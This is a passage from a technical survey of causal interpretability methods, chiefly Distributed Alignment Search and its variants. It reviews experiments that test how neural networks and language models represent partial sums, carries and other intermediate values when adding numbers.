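In the small network that decides whether p and q are both 1, swapping h₁ fails for the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), because h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q mixes the two inputs. But the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, apart from rounding. If we give this combination its source value and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged, the state goes from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The sum of these two values, 1.88, is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network correctly outputs "true". The network's weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and Geiger and colleagues show that rotating the hidden state back gives an IIA of 100%. They call the earlier negative result spurious because the choice of axes was arbitrary.

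The same thing can happen with addition. As an illustration, take a network with two neurons:

h₁ = (x + y + z)/√2  
h₂ = (x + y − z)/√2  
output = √2 · h₁

The network's output is always x + y + z. Its hidden state (h₁, h₂) is (4.24, 0) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (10.61, 2.12) on the source input (4, 5, 6). Under the algorithm (x + y) + z, replacing the base's s = x + y with the source's should give 12. Copying h₁ from the source to the base gives 15, copying h₂ leaves the output at 6, and copying both gives 15, so no choice of whole neurons produces 12.

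A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron, whose squares add up to 1. The hidden state's component along a direction is the weighted sum of its neurons. Along (1, 1)/√2, the component is

(h₁ + h₂)/√2 = x + y

which is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. To replace the 3 with a 9, we move the base's hidden state 6 units along this direction, which adds 6/√2 = 4.24 to each neuron. The new state is (8.49, 4.24) and the output is √2 · 8.49 = 12, as predicted. This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction has an IIA of 100%, while h₁ scores 10% and h₂ scores 6.7%. The output depends on h₁ alone, however, so this success needs a second look, which comes later.

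Even if a variable occupies a group of whole neurons, finding that group by trial and error quickly becomes impractical as layers grow. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing all 601 million ways to choose 16 of the 32 neurons in one layer of a small network would take about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years. For groups of 32 among the 768 neurons of a BERT hidden state, they estimate 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. DAS took 502 seconds on the small network and 1,105 seconds on BERT.

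### How DAS finds the directions

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables, such as s = x + y.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions, k.
3. Start with k random directions at right angles to one another, and make them the rows of a matrix R.
4. Draw a base and a source, and compute the algorithm's output on the base with s set to its source value.
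5. Run the network on the source and save the hidden state h_s. Run it on the base as far as the same place, where the hidden state is h_b, replace h_b with the h′ below, and let the later layers carry on.
6. Adjust R so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay frozen.
7. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

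The replacement in step 5 is

h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b)

If the hidden state has d numbers, R has k rows and d columns. Multiplying h_s − h_b by R gives the difference between source and base along each of the k directions. Multiplying by Rᵀ, which is R with its rows and columns exchanged, converts these k differences into a change to all d neurons. The part of the hidden state at right angles to the k directions keeps its base value. If k = d, the swap replaces the whole hidden state.

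The 2023 paper describes the same operation as rotating both hidden states with a full d × d matrix, exchanging k of the resulting coordinates and rotating back. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shorter form, which needs only the k directions. For two directions in a hidden state of 512 numbers, the shorter form requires learning 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144.

IIA itself can't guide the training. It counts successes, and a tiny change to R usually leaves the count as it was, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow. DAS minimises the cross-entropy instead, which changes smoothly with R. For each pair, let a = A[s ← b′](b) be the algorithm's output after the swap, and let p(a) be the probability that the network assigns to a after its own swap. The loss is

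L(R) = −Σ ln p(a)

summed over the training pairs. If the algorithm's answer is 12 and the network gives 12 a probability of 0.2, the pair adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

The two-neuron network outputs a number instead of probabilities, so we would minimize the squared error. With k = 1, the direction is (cos θ, sin θ), so we only need to learn the angle θ. The table shows the output after the swap at several angles, with (1, 2, 3) as the base.

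| Angle θ | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (7, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −26.6° | 12.00 | 6.00 |
| 0° (swaps h₁) | 15.00 | 12.00 |
| 30° | 14.05 | 15.70 |
| 45° | 12.00 | 15.00 |
| 60° | 9.55 | 12.70 |
| 90° (swaps h₂) | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| The algorithm's output | 12 | 15 |

At 30° both outputs are too high and at 60° both are too low, so small corrections from either side lead to 45°. The angle −26.6° also gives 12 for the first source, but its output for the second is far off. Training on a single pair could therefore end at the wrong direction, since only 45° is right for every pair.

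For a network of realistic size, the researcher usually repeats the training at many places. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for example, studies variables with two values, so it learns a single direction at each candidate layer and token position. Each training run makes five passes over the data, and the paper proposes the best-scoring place as the variable's location.

Like a probe, DAS fits directions to labelled examples, but changing the network's activations along those directions has to change its answer. In their paper on *pyvene*, a software library for interventions, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model had to continue sentences like "Sarah walked because" with "he" or "she". A linear probe read the gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but one-dimensional DAS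 found a direction that changed the pronoun at far fewer of them.

### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, a task from research on human and animal reasoning. Given two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), the network has to judge whether the relations w = x and y = z are both true or both false. Each object was a random list of numbers. The three-layer network made no mistakes, even on objects that were not in its training data.

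The first of the three proposed algorithms computes both relations, w = x and y = z, and then compares them. The second computes only w = x and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the identity of w. The table shows the best IIA for each algorithm in the network's first layer.

| Inner variables | DAS | Search over blocks of neurons | Whole-neuron version of the DAS solution |
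|---|---|---|---|
| w = x and y = z | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| identity of w | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Guessing scores about 0.50, so the network clearly represents the two relations. DAS gives no evidence that it uses the identity of w as a separate variable. The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight directions for each relation, which together take up the whole hidden state. In a layer of 32 neurons, four directions for each relation were enough for 0.97. These scores are on the training pairs, from the best of three runs, but memorisation is unlikely to explain them because a 16 × 16 matrix holds only 256 numbers and there were 640,000 training pairs.

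A plausible explanation for the scores near 0.50 in the third layer is that the network had already combined the relations into the final answer, so no swap could change one relation alone.

Even with a perfect score, the directions for w = x might hold the two objects separately, with later layers comparing them. Similarly, if one neuron in an addition network holds x, another holds y and a later layer adds them, swapping both neurons passes every test for x + y, although the network hasn't computed the sum yet. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS again inside the directions they had found, this time looking for the identity of w. The IIA was about 0.50, so the directions in this network seem to hold the relation itself.

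Their experiment with BERT, again on whether one sentence follows from another, turned out differently. The two sentences differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm had two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether the first word entails the second. In the ninth layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 directions for each variable. But when they searched inside the directions for entailment, they found the identity of the individual word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the directions stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

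The comparison with whole neurons is less certain for BERT. The paper reports the same nine scores for the search over blocks of neurons as for hierarchical equality, which looks like a copying error. The whole-neuron versions of the DAS solutions scored no more than 0.51.

Neither comparison is very demanding. The block search tried only neighbouring neurons, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is a fairer test because one of the rival methods uses gradient descent to learn which neurons to swap. On multiple-choice questions, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the correct option's position. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 77%, the learned choice of neurons 66%, and swapping the whole hidden state 46%. For three facts about cities, DAS led the learned choice of neurons by only 5 to 7 points. Directions still work better than neurons,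 but the advantage is much smaller than the early results suggest.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. It found nothing in small networks. But IIA rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because so many random directions include some that happen to change the output in the desired way.

### Boundless DAS and the price task

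Researchers have to choose k for DAS, and the wrong choice can hide a variable. In the two-neuron network, k = 2 would replace the whole hidden state and give 15. In the 16-neuron layer, using one direction per relation scored 0.88, while using eight scored 1.00. A hidden state with 1,024 numbers allows 1,024 values of k, and each requires a separate training run. Researchers therefore try only a few, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still describes choosing k as a manual search.

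Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size of the subspace something that training can adjust. Their method, Boundless DAS, rotates the hidden state with a full d × d matrix and learns a boundary, b, between the coordinates to swap and those to keep. At first the boundary is soft. For a variable that occupies the first coordinates, the weight of coordinate i is roughly

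mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^((i − b)/β))

and the new coordinate is mᵢ times the source's value plus (1 − mᵢ) times the base's. With b = 10 and β = 2, coordinate 8 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 12 takes 27%. Gradient descent can move such a boundary a little at a time. During training β shrinks towards zero, which sharpens the boundary, and for the final evaluation each weight becomes exactly 0 or 1. If there are several variables, each has a lower boundary as well.

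Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, for example 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. Alpaca got 85% of the answers right. Each hidden state had 4,096 numbers, so the rotation matrix was 4,096 by 4,096, with about 16.8 million entries.

They compared four algorithms. The baseline in the table is the approximate IIA with random directions in place of learned ones.

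| Inner variables | Best IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| the two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

For example, suppose the base has limits of 2 and 6 dollars and a price of 1 dollar, so the answer is no. If the source's price is above its own lower limit, copying the variable for that comparison into the base should change the base's answer to yes, because 1 dollar is already below the upper limit.

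The second algorithm adds another check to the first. Corrected for the baseline, these two reach 80% and 72%, while the midpoint algorithm reaches 25% and the interval algorithm 30%. That is good evidence for the limit checks over the other two algorithms. The checks first appear clearly around the tenth layer, shortly after the price in the prompt, and later at the final token, where Alpaca gives its answer. In the successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the hidden state.

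Some of the IIA scores are higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state than it reached on its own. They also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca had answered wrongly, and the algorithm with both checks still had an IIA of 0.71. They take this to suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer.

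A matrix with 16.8 million numbers can fit accidental patterns, so the most useful evidence comes from testing the learned directions on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained them for limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, where the IIA was 0.94, and then applied them unchanged to limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, where it was 0.95. Directions for the algorithm with both checks still scored 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and also 0.83 when the answer had to be "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. In a copy of the model with random weights, the best directions reached 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer, and they scored zero on all the new prompts.

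### Later variants

Alpaca's task has one answer, but a prompt about a city may ask for any of several facts, and DAS may not separate them. If the base prompt asks for the continent of Paris and the source is about Tokyo, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. Directions that encode everything about the city would also pass this test, since the prompt asks only about the continent. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores both how often a swap changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so that the model still says people in Paris speak French. Its Multi-task DAS trains the directions on both requirements at once, and it did better than the other methods tested on Llama2-7B.

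In column addition, ordinary DAS already enforces much of this second requirement, because copying the whole ones sum instead of only the carry would usually make the last digit wrong and raise the loss.

*HyperDAS* removes the trial and error over token positions. Sun and colleagues train a second network that takes a description in words, such as "the country of a city", together with the hidden states for both prompts. This network selects which tokens to swap between and adjusts the directions to suit the description. Using 128 of the 4,096 directions in Llama3-8B, HyperDAS set a new best result on the city facts and similar data. Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful tool could inject new information into the model instead of finding what is already there.

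*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition where one team added non-linear functions to DAS during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the team's simpler version raised the average IIA for a city's continent from 75% to 84% and for its country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone concludes that the model really contains these variables, because flexible non-linear maps can find almost anything.

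### What the method takes for granted

The researcher has to supply the algorithm, because DAS does not discover one. The researcher also has to be able to produce pairs of inputs that differ in the chosen variable.

DAS also assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace, the set of points reachable by moving along the k directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in Llama, explains that the value of such a linear feature comes from projecting the hidden state onto a line. The variable's values can still lie on a curve within the subspace. For example, a network could place the 19 possible values of x + y around a circle. Because a circle lies in a plane, DAS could still swap the value with k = 2.

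Some ways of storing a value fall outside the assumption. For example, a network might store z in h₂ and x + y in h₁, but flip the sign of h₁ whenever z is odd, then undo the flip before adding z. On the base (1, 2, 3), h₁ is −3, and on the source (4, 5, 6) it is 9. If we copy the 9 into the base run, the network flips its sign because the base's z is odd, and outputs −9 + 3 = −6 instead of 12. A non-linear map that first corrected the sign would make the swap work. Geiger and colleagues allow for such maps in principle, but chose rotations because non-linear maps are harder to compute.

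When an algorithm has several variables, DAS gives each its own set of directions, at right angles to the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as the hypothesis that a hidden state, suitably transformed, splits into one part for each variable and a remainder that doesn't matter for the task. Laird's tutorial *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024) justifies the right angles by saying that the variables are independent. In column addition, however, the carry depends on the ones sum. Suppose both variables are in the same layer, and we copy only the ones sum from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. The old carry of 1 stays in place, so the network outputs 99, while the algorithm recomputes the carry and gives 89. To pass this test, the ones sum has to be at an earlier stage of the network than the carry.

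Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers also assume a low loss is sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. A high loss is hard to interpret too. Training can stop at directions that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so researchers repeat it from several random starts. The variable could also be at a layer nobody tried, or need more than k directions. Wu and colleagues say that a failed search, even with Boundless DAS, does not prove the structure is missing.

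## What the tests have found in networks that add

### Partial sums in GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to follow a sum of three numbers through the layers of their fine-tuned GPT-2 small. Besides the graphs for the three partial sums and the single-step total, they tested three graphs that each store only one input. The graph for x, for example, has an inner variable P = x and the output P + y + z. It should score well in layers where the network still keeps x separate from y and z.

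Each search covered all 4,608 numbers in a layer and used 256,000 training pairs. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 directions gave similar results. With 256 directions, the scores changed gradually with depth:

- Up to layer 4, swaps of x, y or z alone succeed, so the network still stores the three numbers separately.
- Between layers 4 and 11, every candidate except the total is only partly accurate. The scores for x + y and for z are higher than the rest.
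- At layer 11, only the total still passes.

The middle layers fit (x + y) + z better than the alternatives. Once a network has merged x and y, swapping x alone should fail, while swapping x + y or z should still work. Pîslar and colleagues think GPT-2's design explains why this order fits better. Each position in the prompt receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the network can combine x with y at y's position, but z isn't available there yet.

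A high score for x + y in the first few layers would be weak evidence that the network has added them, because a subspace there could contain x and y separately. The evidence is stronger if the scores for x and y drop while the score for x + y stays high.

The total's perfect score at every layer is much less informative. Copying all 4,608 numbers makes the later layers run exactly as they do on the source, so the total would pass at any layer of any network that adds correctly. The perfect scores do show that 256 directions, about 6% of the layer, are enough, but not where the network computes the total or whether it computes a partial sum first.

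### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues take the partial scores to mean that a layer stores different quantities for different inputs, so they built combined algorithms that choose a graph according to the input. In their example, the algorithm computes (x + y) + z when x is 3 or less, x + (y + z) when x is 4, 5 or 6, and the total in one step when x is greater than 6. The two graphs with an intermediate step cover 600 of the 1,000 inputs, so this combination has a "strength" of 60%. Computing the total in one step for every input would guarantee an IIA of 100% but give a strength of zero.

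To build a combination for a real layer, they tested swaps between all 1,000 inputs for every candidate. For each one, they ranked the inputs by how well their swaps worked, then added them to a group, best first, as long as the group's IIA stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its candidate, repeated the process with the remaining inputs, and assigned any inputs left over to the total.

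The experiment at layer 7 used thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At the higher thresholds, combining x + y with x or y covered more inputs than any of them alone, and combining all the candidates covered the most. At 80% the advantage disappeared. In a second experiment, on 64 logical expressions, two algorithms each covered less than half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while their combination covered 88%.

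Some of this gain comes from the procedure. It starts with the largest group of inputs that any single candidate covers and then only adds to it, so a combination never covers fewer inputs than its best member. The same swaps are also used to choose the groups and to score them, and the threshold applies only to swaps within a group. The account would be more convincing if the inputs in a group had something simple in common, such as a small x. The partial scores could also arise if the network uses one method for all inputs and DAS found only some of the right directions.

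### Counting up and down

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied counting, a simpler kind of addition. The network receives between 1 and 20 "demonstration" tokens followed by a trigger token, and must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. No token stands for a number. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the training data, and analysed only networks that were more than 99% accurate.

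They compared three programs that all solve the task:

- Up-Down keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response. It stops at zero.
- Up-Up keeps two counts, one for each kind of token, and stops when they are equal.
- The third program keeps no count. At every step it goes back over all the tokens so far, adds 1 for each demonstration and subtracts 1 for each response, and stops when the sum is zero.

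Swaps can distinguish Up-Down from Up-Up. For example, the base might have five demonstrations and two responses so far, leaving three to go, while the source has eight demonstrations and six responses, leaving two. If the network uses Up-Down, copying the source's count into the base should make the network produce two more responses. If it uses Up-Up, copying the source's demonstration count of 8 while keeping the base's response count of 2 should make it produce six more.

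The recurrent networks aligned with Up-Down. A recurrent network carries only a single hidden state from one token to the next, so it has to store the quantity there, but it could have used two counts instead of one. The networks' variable was also "graded", meaning it behaved partly like a point on a continuous scale rather than like a whole number in a computer program.

The small transformers aligned with the program that keeps no count. A transformer has access to all the earlier tokens at every step, so it can recompute the quantity each time. Transformers that encode token positions could partly use position instead of counting, except when Grant and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens to make position unreliable. They also prove that a transformer with too few attention layers (the parts that move information between positions) can't solve such tasks by passing a running count from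 step to step. Networks with different architectures can therefore need different algorithms to reach the same accuracy.

With the rotations that DAS normally uses, some alignments were very good, some were only approximate, and some failed, depending on the type of network, its size and seemingly unimportant details of the task. Grant and colleagues then allowed a wider class of linear maps, which let them control the networks' behaviour in cases where rotations had failed.

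### The carry in a benchmark

None of these experiments looked for a carry. Mueller and colleagues looked for one in their benchmark, using two-digit sums and randomly chosen sources. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2, an openly available model from Google.

DAS scored 54% on average across Llama's layers and 65% at the best layer, compared with 31% and 35% in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable. They attribute the difference between the models to how they split up text, since only Llama treats a number such as 91 as a single token.

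On random pairs, the baseline for the carry is about 50.5%, so a score of 54% is only slightly better than the baseline. After correcting for this, Llama's average is about 7% and its best layer reaches 29%. Gemma's scores would be lower than those of a location that does nothing, which suggests that swaps often changed answers they should have left alone, as swapping the whole ones sum would.

### Carry swaps in written-out sums

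Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the carry under stricter conditions. Dalton used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have released versions from several stages of its training. The study compared an early version, trained on example answers, with the final version, which was also trained on people's or judges' preferences and on problems with checkable answers. Both versions wrote out their working for four-digit sums, and Dalton made the swaps partway through this text, near the point where the model starts on the tens or hundreds column.

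Dalton chose pairs where the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. In a made-up example, the base is 1,237 + 4,145 = 5,382 and the source is 3,621 + 2,151 = 5,772. Both answers end in 2, but only the base has a carry into the tens column. Copying the source's carry value into the base should change only the tens digit, giving 5,372. A swap with no effect scores 0% on such pairs.

The search used Boundless DAS with 1,024 training pairs. It covered four of the model's 32 layers and two places in the text, just after the previous column and just before the target column. Dalton used 256 further pairs to choose the best setting, which was layer 7 just before the target column in both versions. He then ran the final test on 64 new pairs.

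| Measure on the 64 test pairs | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer as predicted (IIA) | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed as predicted | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |
| Share of the hidden state swapped | 52.2% | 51.3% |

The swaps worked for one pair in the early version and eight of 64 pairs (12.5%) in the final version. With so few pairs, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 23%, but even 23% is far from control of the carry. The subspaces also had more than 2,000 directions. A carry has only two values, so a search that needs that many directions has probably not isolated it.

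Dalton also tried replacing whole hidden states, which requires no learned directions. Copying the layer 27 states of the eight tokens before the target column didn't produce the predicted answer on any of 64 pairs, so the failure doesn't come only from the restriction to rotations. It is plausibly because the model can use the text it has already written. Its working often includes phrases like "carry over 1", and copying a few hidden states leaves those words in place. In the final version, blocking attention to statements about carries disturbed the model's later predictions more than blocking attention to random passages did, which is consistent with this explanation.

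Dalton reports that probes could decode carries in both versions, but the evidence is modest. At the end of the prompt, probes for the incoming carry were right 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the final version, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, they were right only 57% and 61% of the time. Neither position was tied to a particular column, so the probes may have missed the moment when the carry mattered. Steering the model along the probes' directions didn't move its answers towards the predicted ones.

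### Separate circuits for separate digits

The digits of the answer may be easier to find than a carry. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each control one digit of a three-digit sum. They searched the MLPs, the parts of a transformer's layers that process each token position separately. To find neurons for the ones digit, they looked for activations that distinguish between different sums in the ones column. Such a neuron should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, for example, because both have 7 + 1 in that column.

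They then swapped one group of neurons at a time. With the base 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 261 + 512 = 773, copying the ones-digit group from the source to the base should change the answer to 573. None of the main test problems had a carry, and the base and source answers differed in every digit, so a swap with no effect would score zero. The table shows how often each model's answer changed to exactly the predicted one over 200 pairs.

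| Model | Ones digit | Tens digit | Hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps usually affected the intended digit more than the others. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the group for the hundreds digit raised the average probability of the predicted answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, while answers with other combinations of digits gained far less. But the groups in that model contained about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer on average, and Baeumel and colleagues report the results for whichever selection cutoff worked best. The results are good evidence that the model handles the digits partly separately, but the success rates don't rule out other processes.

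A further test on Llama 3 8B introduced carries. The base was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 347 + 415 = 762, where the ones column adds up to 12. Copying the ones group should give 582 if the carry is copied with the digit, and 572 if only the digit changes. Over 200 such pairs, the probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. The result was the same for carries from the tens to the hundreds, where the probability of 528 rose more than that of 628.

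Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles the carry. Their result rules out a match between the ones group and the variable o in column addition, because changing o from 8 to 12 would also change the carry. The network could still be using column addition, since the group may store only the last digit of o, at a stage where the network has already computed the carry elsewhere. A network without any carry could also produce this result.

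### Addition on circles

One way to add without a carry is to represent numbers as angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that language models do this. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary of the proposal, models store numbers on a helix, a curve that combines circles with a straight line, and add them with a "Clock" algorithm. Researchers had already found a similar method in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do.

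To add 27 and 64 on a circle with 100 positions, where each step is 3.6 degrees, start with their angles, 97.2 and 230.4 degrees. The angles add up to 327.6 degrees, which is the position of 91. This gives the correct tens digit, 9, without computing a carry from 7 + 4. A circle with 10 positions gives the last digit. On it, 27 is at 252 degrees and 64 is at 144, and their sum is 396 degrees, or 36 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 1.

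*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides the most detailed evidence for this kind of addition in Llama-3.1-8B. It begins with questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so it might move six places around that circle. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, but only the second produces 14 along the way.

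DAS located the inputs and the answer at the last token of the prompt, using 8-dimensional subspaces for months and weekdays and 16-dimensional ones for hours and ordinary sums. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the number of months had an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while the IIA for the answer soon reached 100%. The network therefore seems to combine the two inputs in this MLP.

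The strongest evidence for the intermediate 14 comes from swaps between different kinds of question. The experimenters copied the answer's subspace from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. The addition prompt then produced the full sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model added 100 and output 114 instead of 14. If the model had already converted the sum to February, the subspace would not have distinguished 14 from 2. Sums of 3 and 15, which both stand for March, also led to different numbers. Even when the model had answered a months question wrongly, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a months question, made the model name the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

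Finding the sum in the months questions is much more informative than finding the total in an ordinary sum, because the months sum is an intermediate value that the network might not have represented. In a + b, the total is also the answer, so a location can pass the test for it without providing any evidence about the steps in between.

The network appears to compute the sum simultaneously on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. The study identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, in groups that each serve one circle. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers.

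The smaller circles help distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are close together on the large one. On the circle with 100 positions, 90 and 91 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle with two positions they are on opposite sides. When the experimenters removed only the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

The paper calls this "base-10 addition" because the circles match the decimal system, not because the model uses the column method with its carries. The account is also incomplete. The experimenters had to amplify changes to the positions on the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers, so other features probably contribute.

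### Collections of heuristics

In their 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models add with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single coherent procedure. Baeumel and colleagues describe this bag as a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might respond to results between 200 and 290, and another to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

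Such patterns can combine to produce an exact answer. For 27 + 64, suppose one group of neurons favours results in the nineties, another favours odd results, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Only 91 meets all three conditions. No variable in this process is a carry, although the neurons that favour the nineties have to respond differently to 27 + 64 and 21 + 64, which is 85.

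This account is partly compatible with the others. A neuron that responds to odd results fits the circle with two positions, and one that responds to remainders after division by 5 fits the circle with five. Baeumel and colleagues examined the most selective neurons in their digit groups and found similar patterns. One neuron in the ones group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results between 900 and 999. They describe this as a small exploratory analysis, but it suggests that some heuristics are parts of a larger procedure. Whether we call the whole an algorithm depends partly on how regularly the parts work together, which a list of individual neurons doesn't show.

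### Values that a network represents but does not use

A network may also contain the intermediate values of an algorithm without using them as the algorithm would. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show this with a task related to place value. Their networks receive a number N, a base B and a position D, and must output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The textbook solution is

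digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. With N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, the steps are 10¹ = 10, then 345/10 = 34.5, then 34, and finally the remainder 4, which is the tens digit.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers, which correctly answered 99.83% of new combinations of number and base. At the token for D, probes recovered the intermediate values, explaining essentially all of the variation in B^D and 96% of the variation in N/B^D. On this evidence alone, a researcher might well conclude that the networks follow the formula.

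Darade and Thorat swapped only the information that the output positions receive from the token for D through attention, replacing it with the same information from a source input. A source with a different N or B never changed the answer, as it should have if this route carried N/B^D. When the source differed only in D, the answer changed to the source's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carries the requested position but not the quotient, even though a probe can read the quotient from the same token.

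A broader search found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that come together only near the output. This makes it unlikely that the network computes the quotient early and passes it on. The network could still carry out some of the formula's steps at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat didn't fully analyse. Probes could also decode the intermediate values to a substantial degree from networks with random weights, so part of their success had little to do with the task.

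### What a low score permits one to infer

The failed searches for a carry have several possible explanations, and a low IIA alone can't distinguish between them. The most interesting is that the network computes no carry. This is more credible for Llama-3.1-8B because there is evidence that it uses another method, addition on circles, and removing a few of the neurons involved ruins most answers. That evidence is stronger than a failed search, but a network can use several methods together, so it doesn't by itself show that the network computes no carry.

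The carry may also be present in a form that a rotation can't isolate, such as a value whose sign depends on another digit. In Grant and colleagues' counting networks, a different kind of map succeeded where rotations failed. A more general linear alignment has since appeared to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, though the alignment itself may be responsible for that success.

The researchers may also have looked in the wrong place. Dalton tried four layers and two positions, so the search would have missed a carry that was spread over many tokens or present only at another layer. A carry might also never appear in the hidden states between layers. In Llama, a single MLP turns the two inputs of a months question into their sum. If it computes a carry in the process, the carry exists only inside that MLP, while DAS usually searches the states before and after it.

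Finally, the search may have been too weak. Pîslar and colleagues used 256,000 training pairs to learn roughly 1.2 million parameters for each 256-dimensional subspace. Dalton had 1,024 pairs for a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries. In Llama, DAS works well for other variables, such as the starting month, so a general failure of the method is unlikely to explain the low score for the carry. Dalton's experiments on Olmo include no such success. If Dalton's search, with the same 1,024 pairs, could transfer a digit of the answer from one sum to another, its failure to transfer the carry would be much stronger evidence.

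## Reasoning shortcuts: correct sums from wrong intermediate values

A network can have a variable for each step of an algorithm, at a known location, and still hold the wrong values there. Suppose a network receives pictures of a 3 and a 5, classifies them as 2 and 6, and adds these to output 8, which is the correct sum even though both digits are wrong. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. They study systems like DeepProbLog, which pass the predicted digits directly to a hand-written addition rule, so nobody has to search the hidden states for them.

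### What counts as a shortcut

For two images, let p₁(c₁) be the probability that the network gives to reading the first as c₁, and p₂(c₂) the same for the second. The addition rule then gives the sum y the probability

P(y) = Σ p₁(c₁) · p₂(c₂), over all readings with c₁ + c₂ = y

Training maximises the log-likelihood, which is the average of ln P(correct sum) over the training pairs. If the network assigns probability 1 to the digits 2 and 6 when the pictures show 3 and 5, P(8) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, the highest possible value. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of digits to images that reaches the maximum log-likelihood on the training set but does not match the true digits.

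The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. A network that misclassifies the 3 as an 8 outputs 13, which lowers the log-likelihood, so further training or more examples can correct it. A shortcut already achieves the highest possible log-likelihood, so training has no error to correct.

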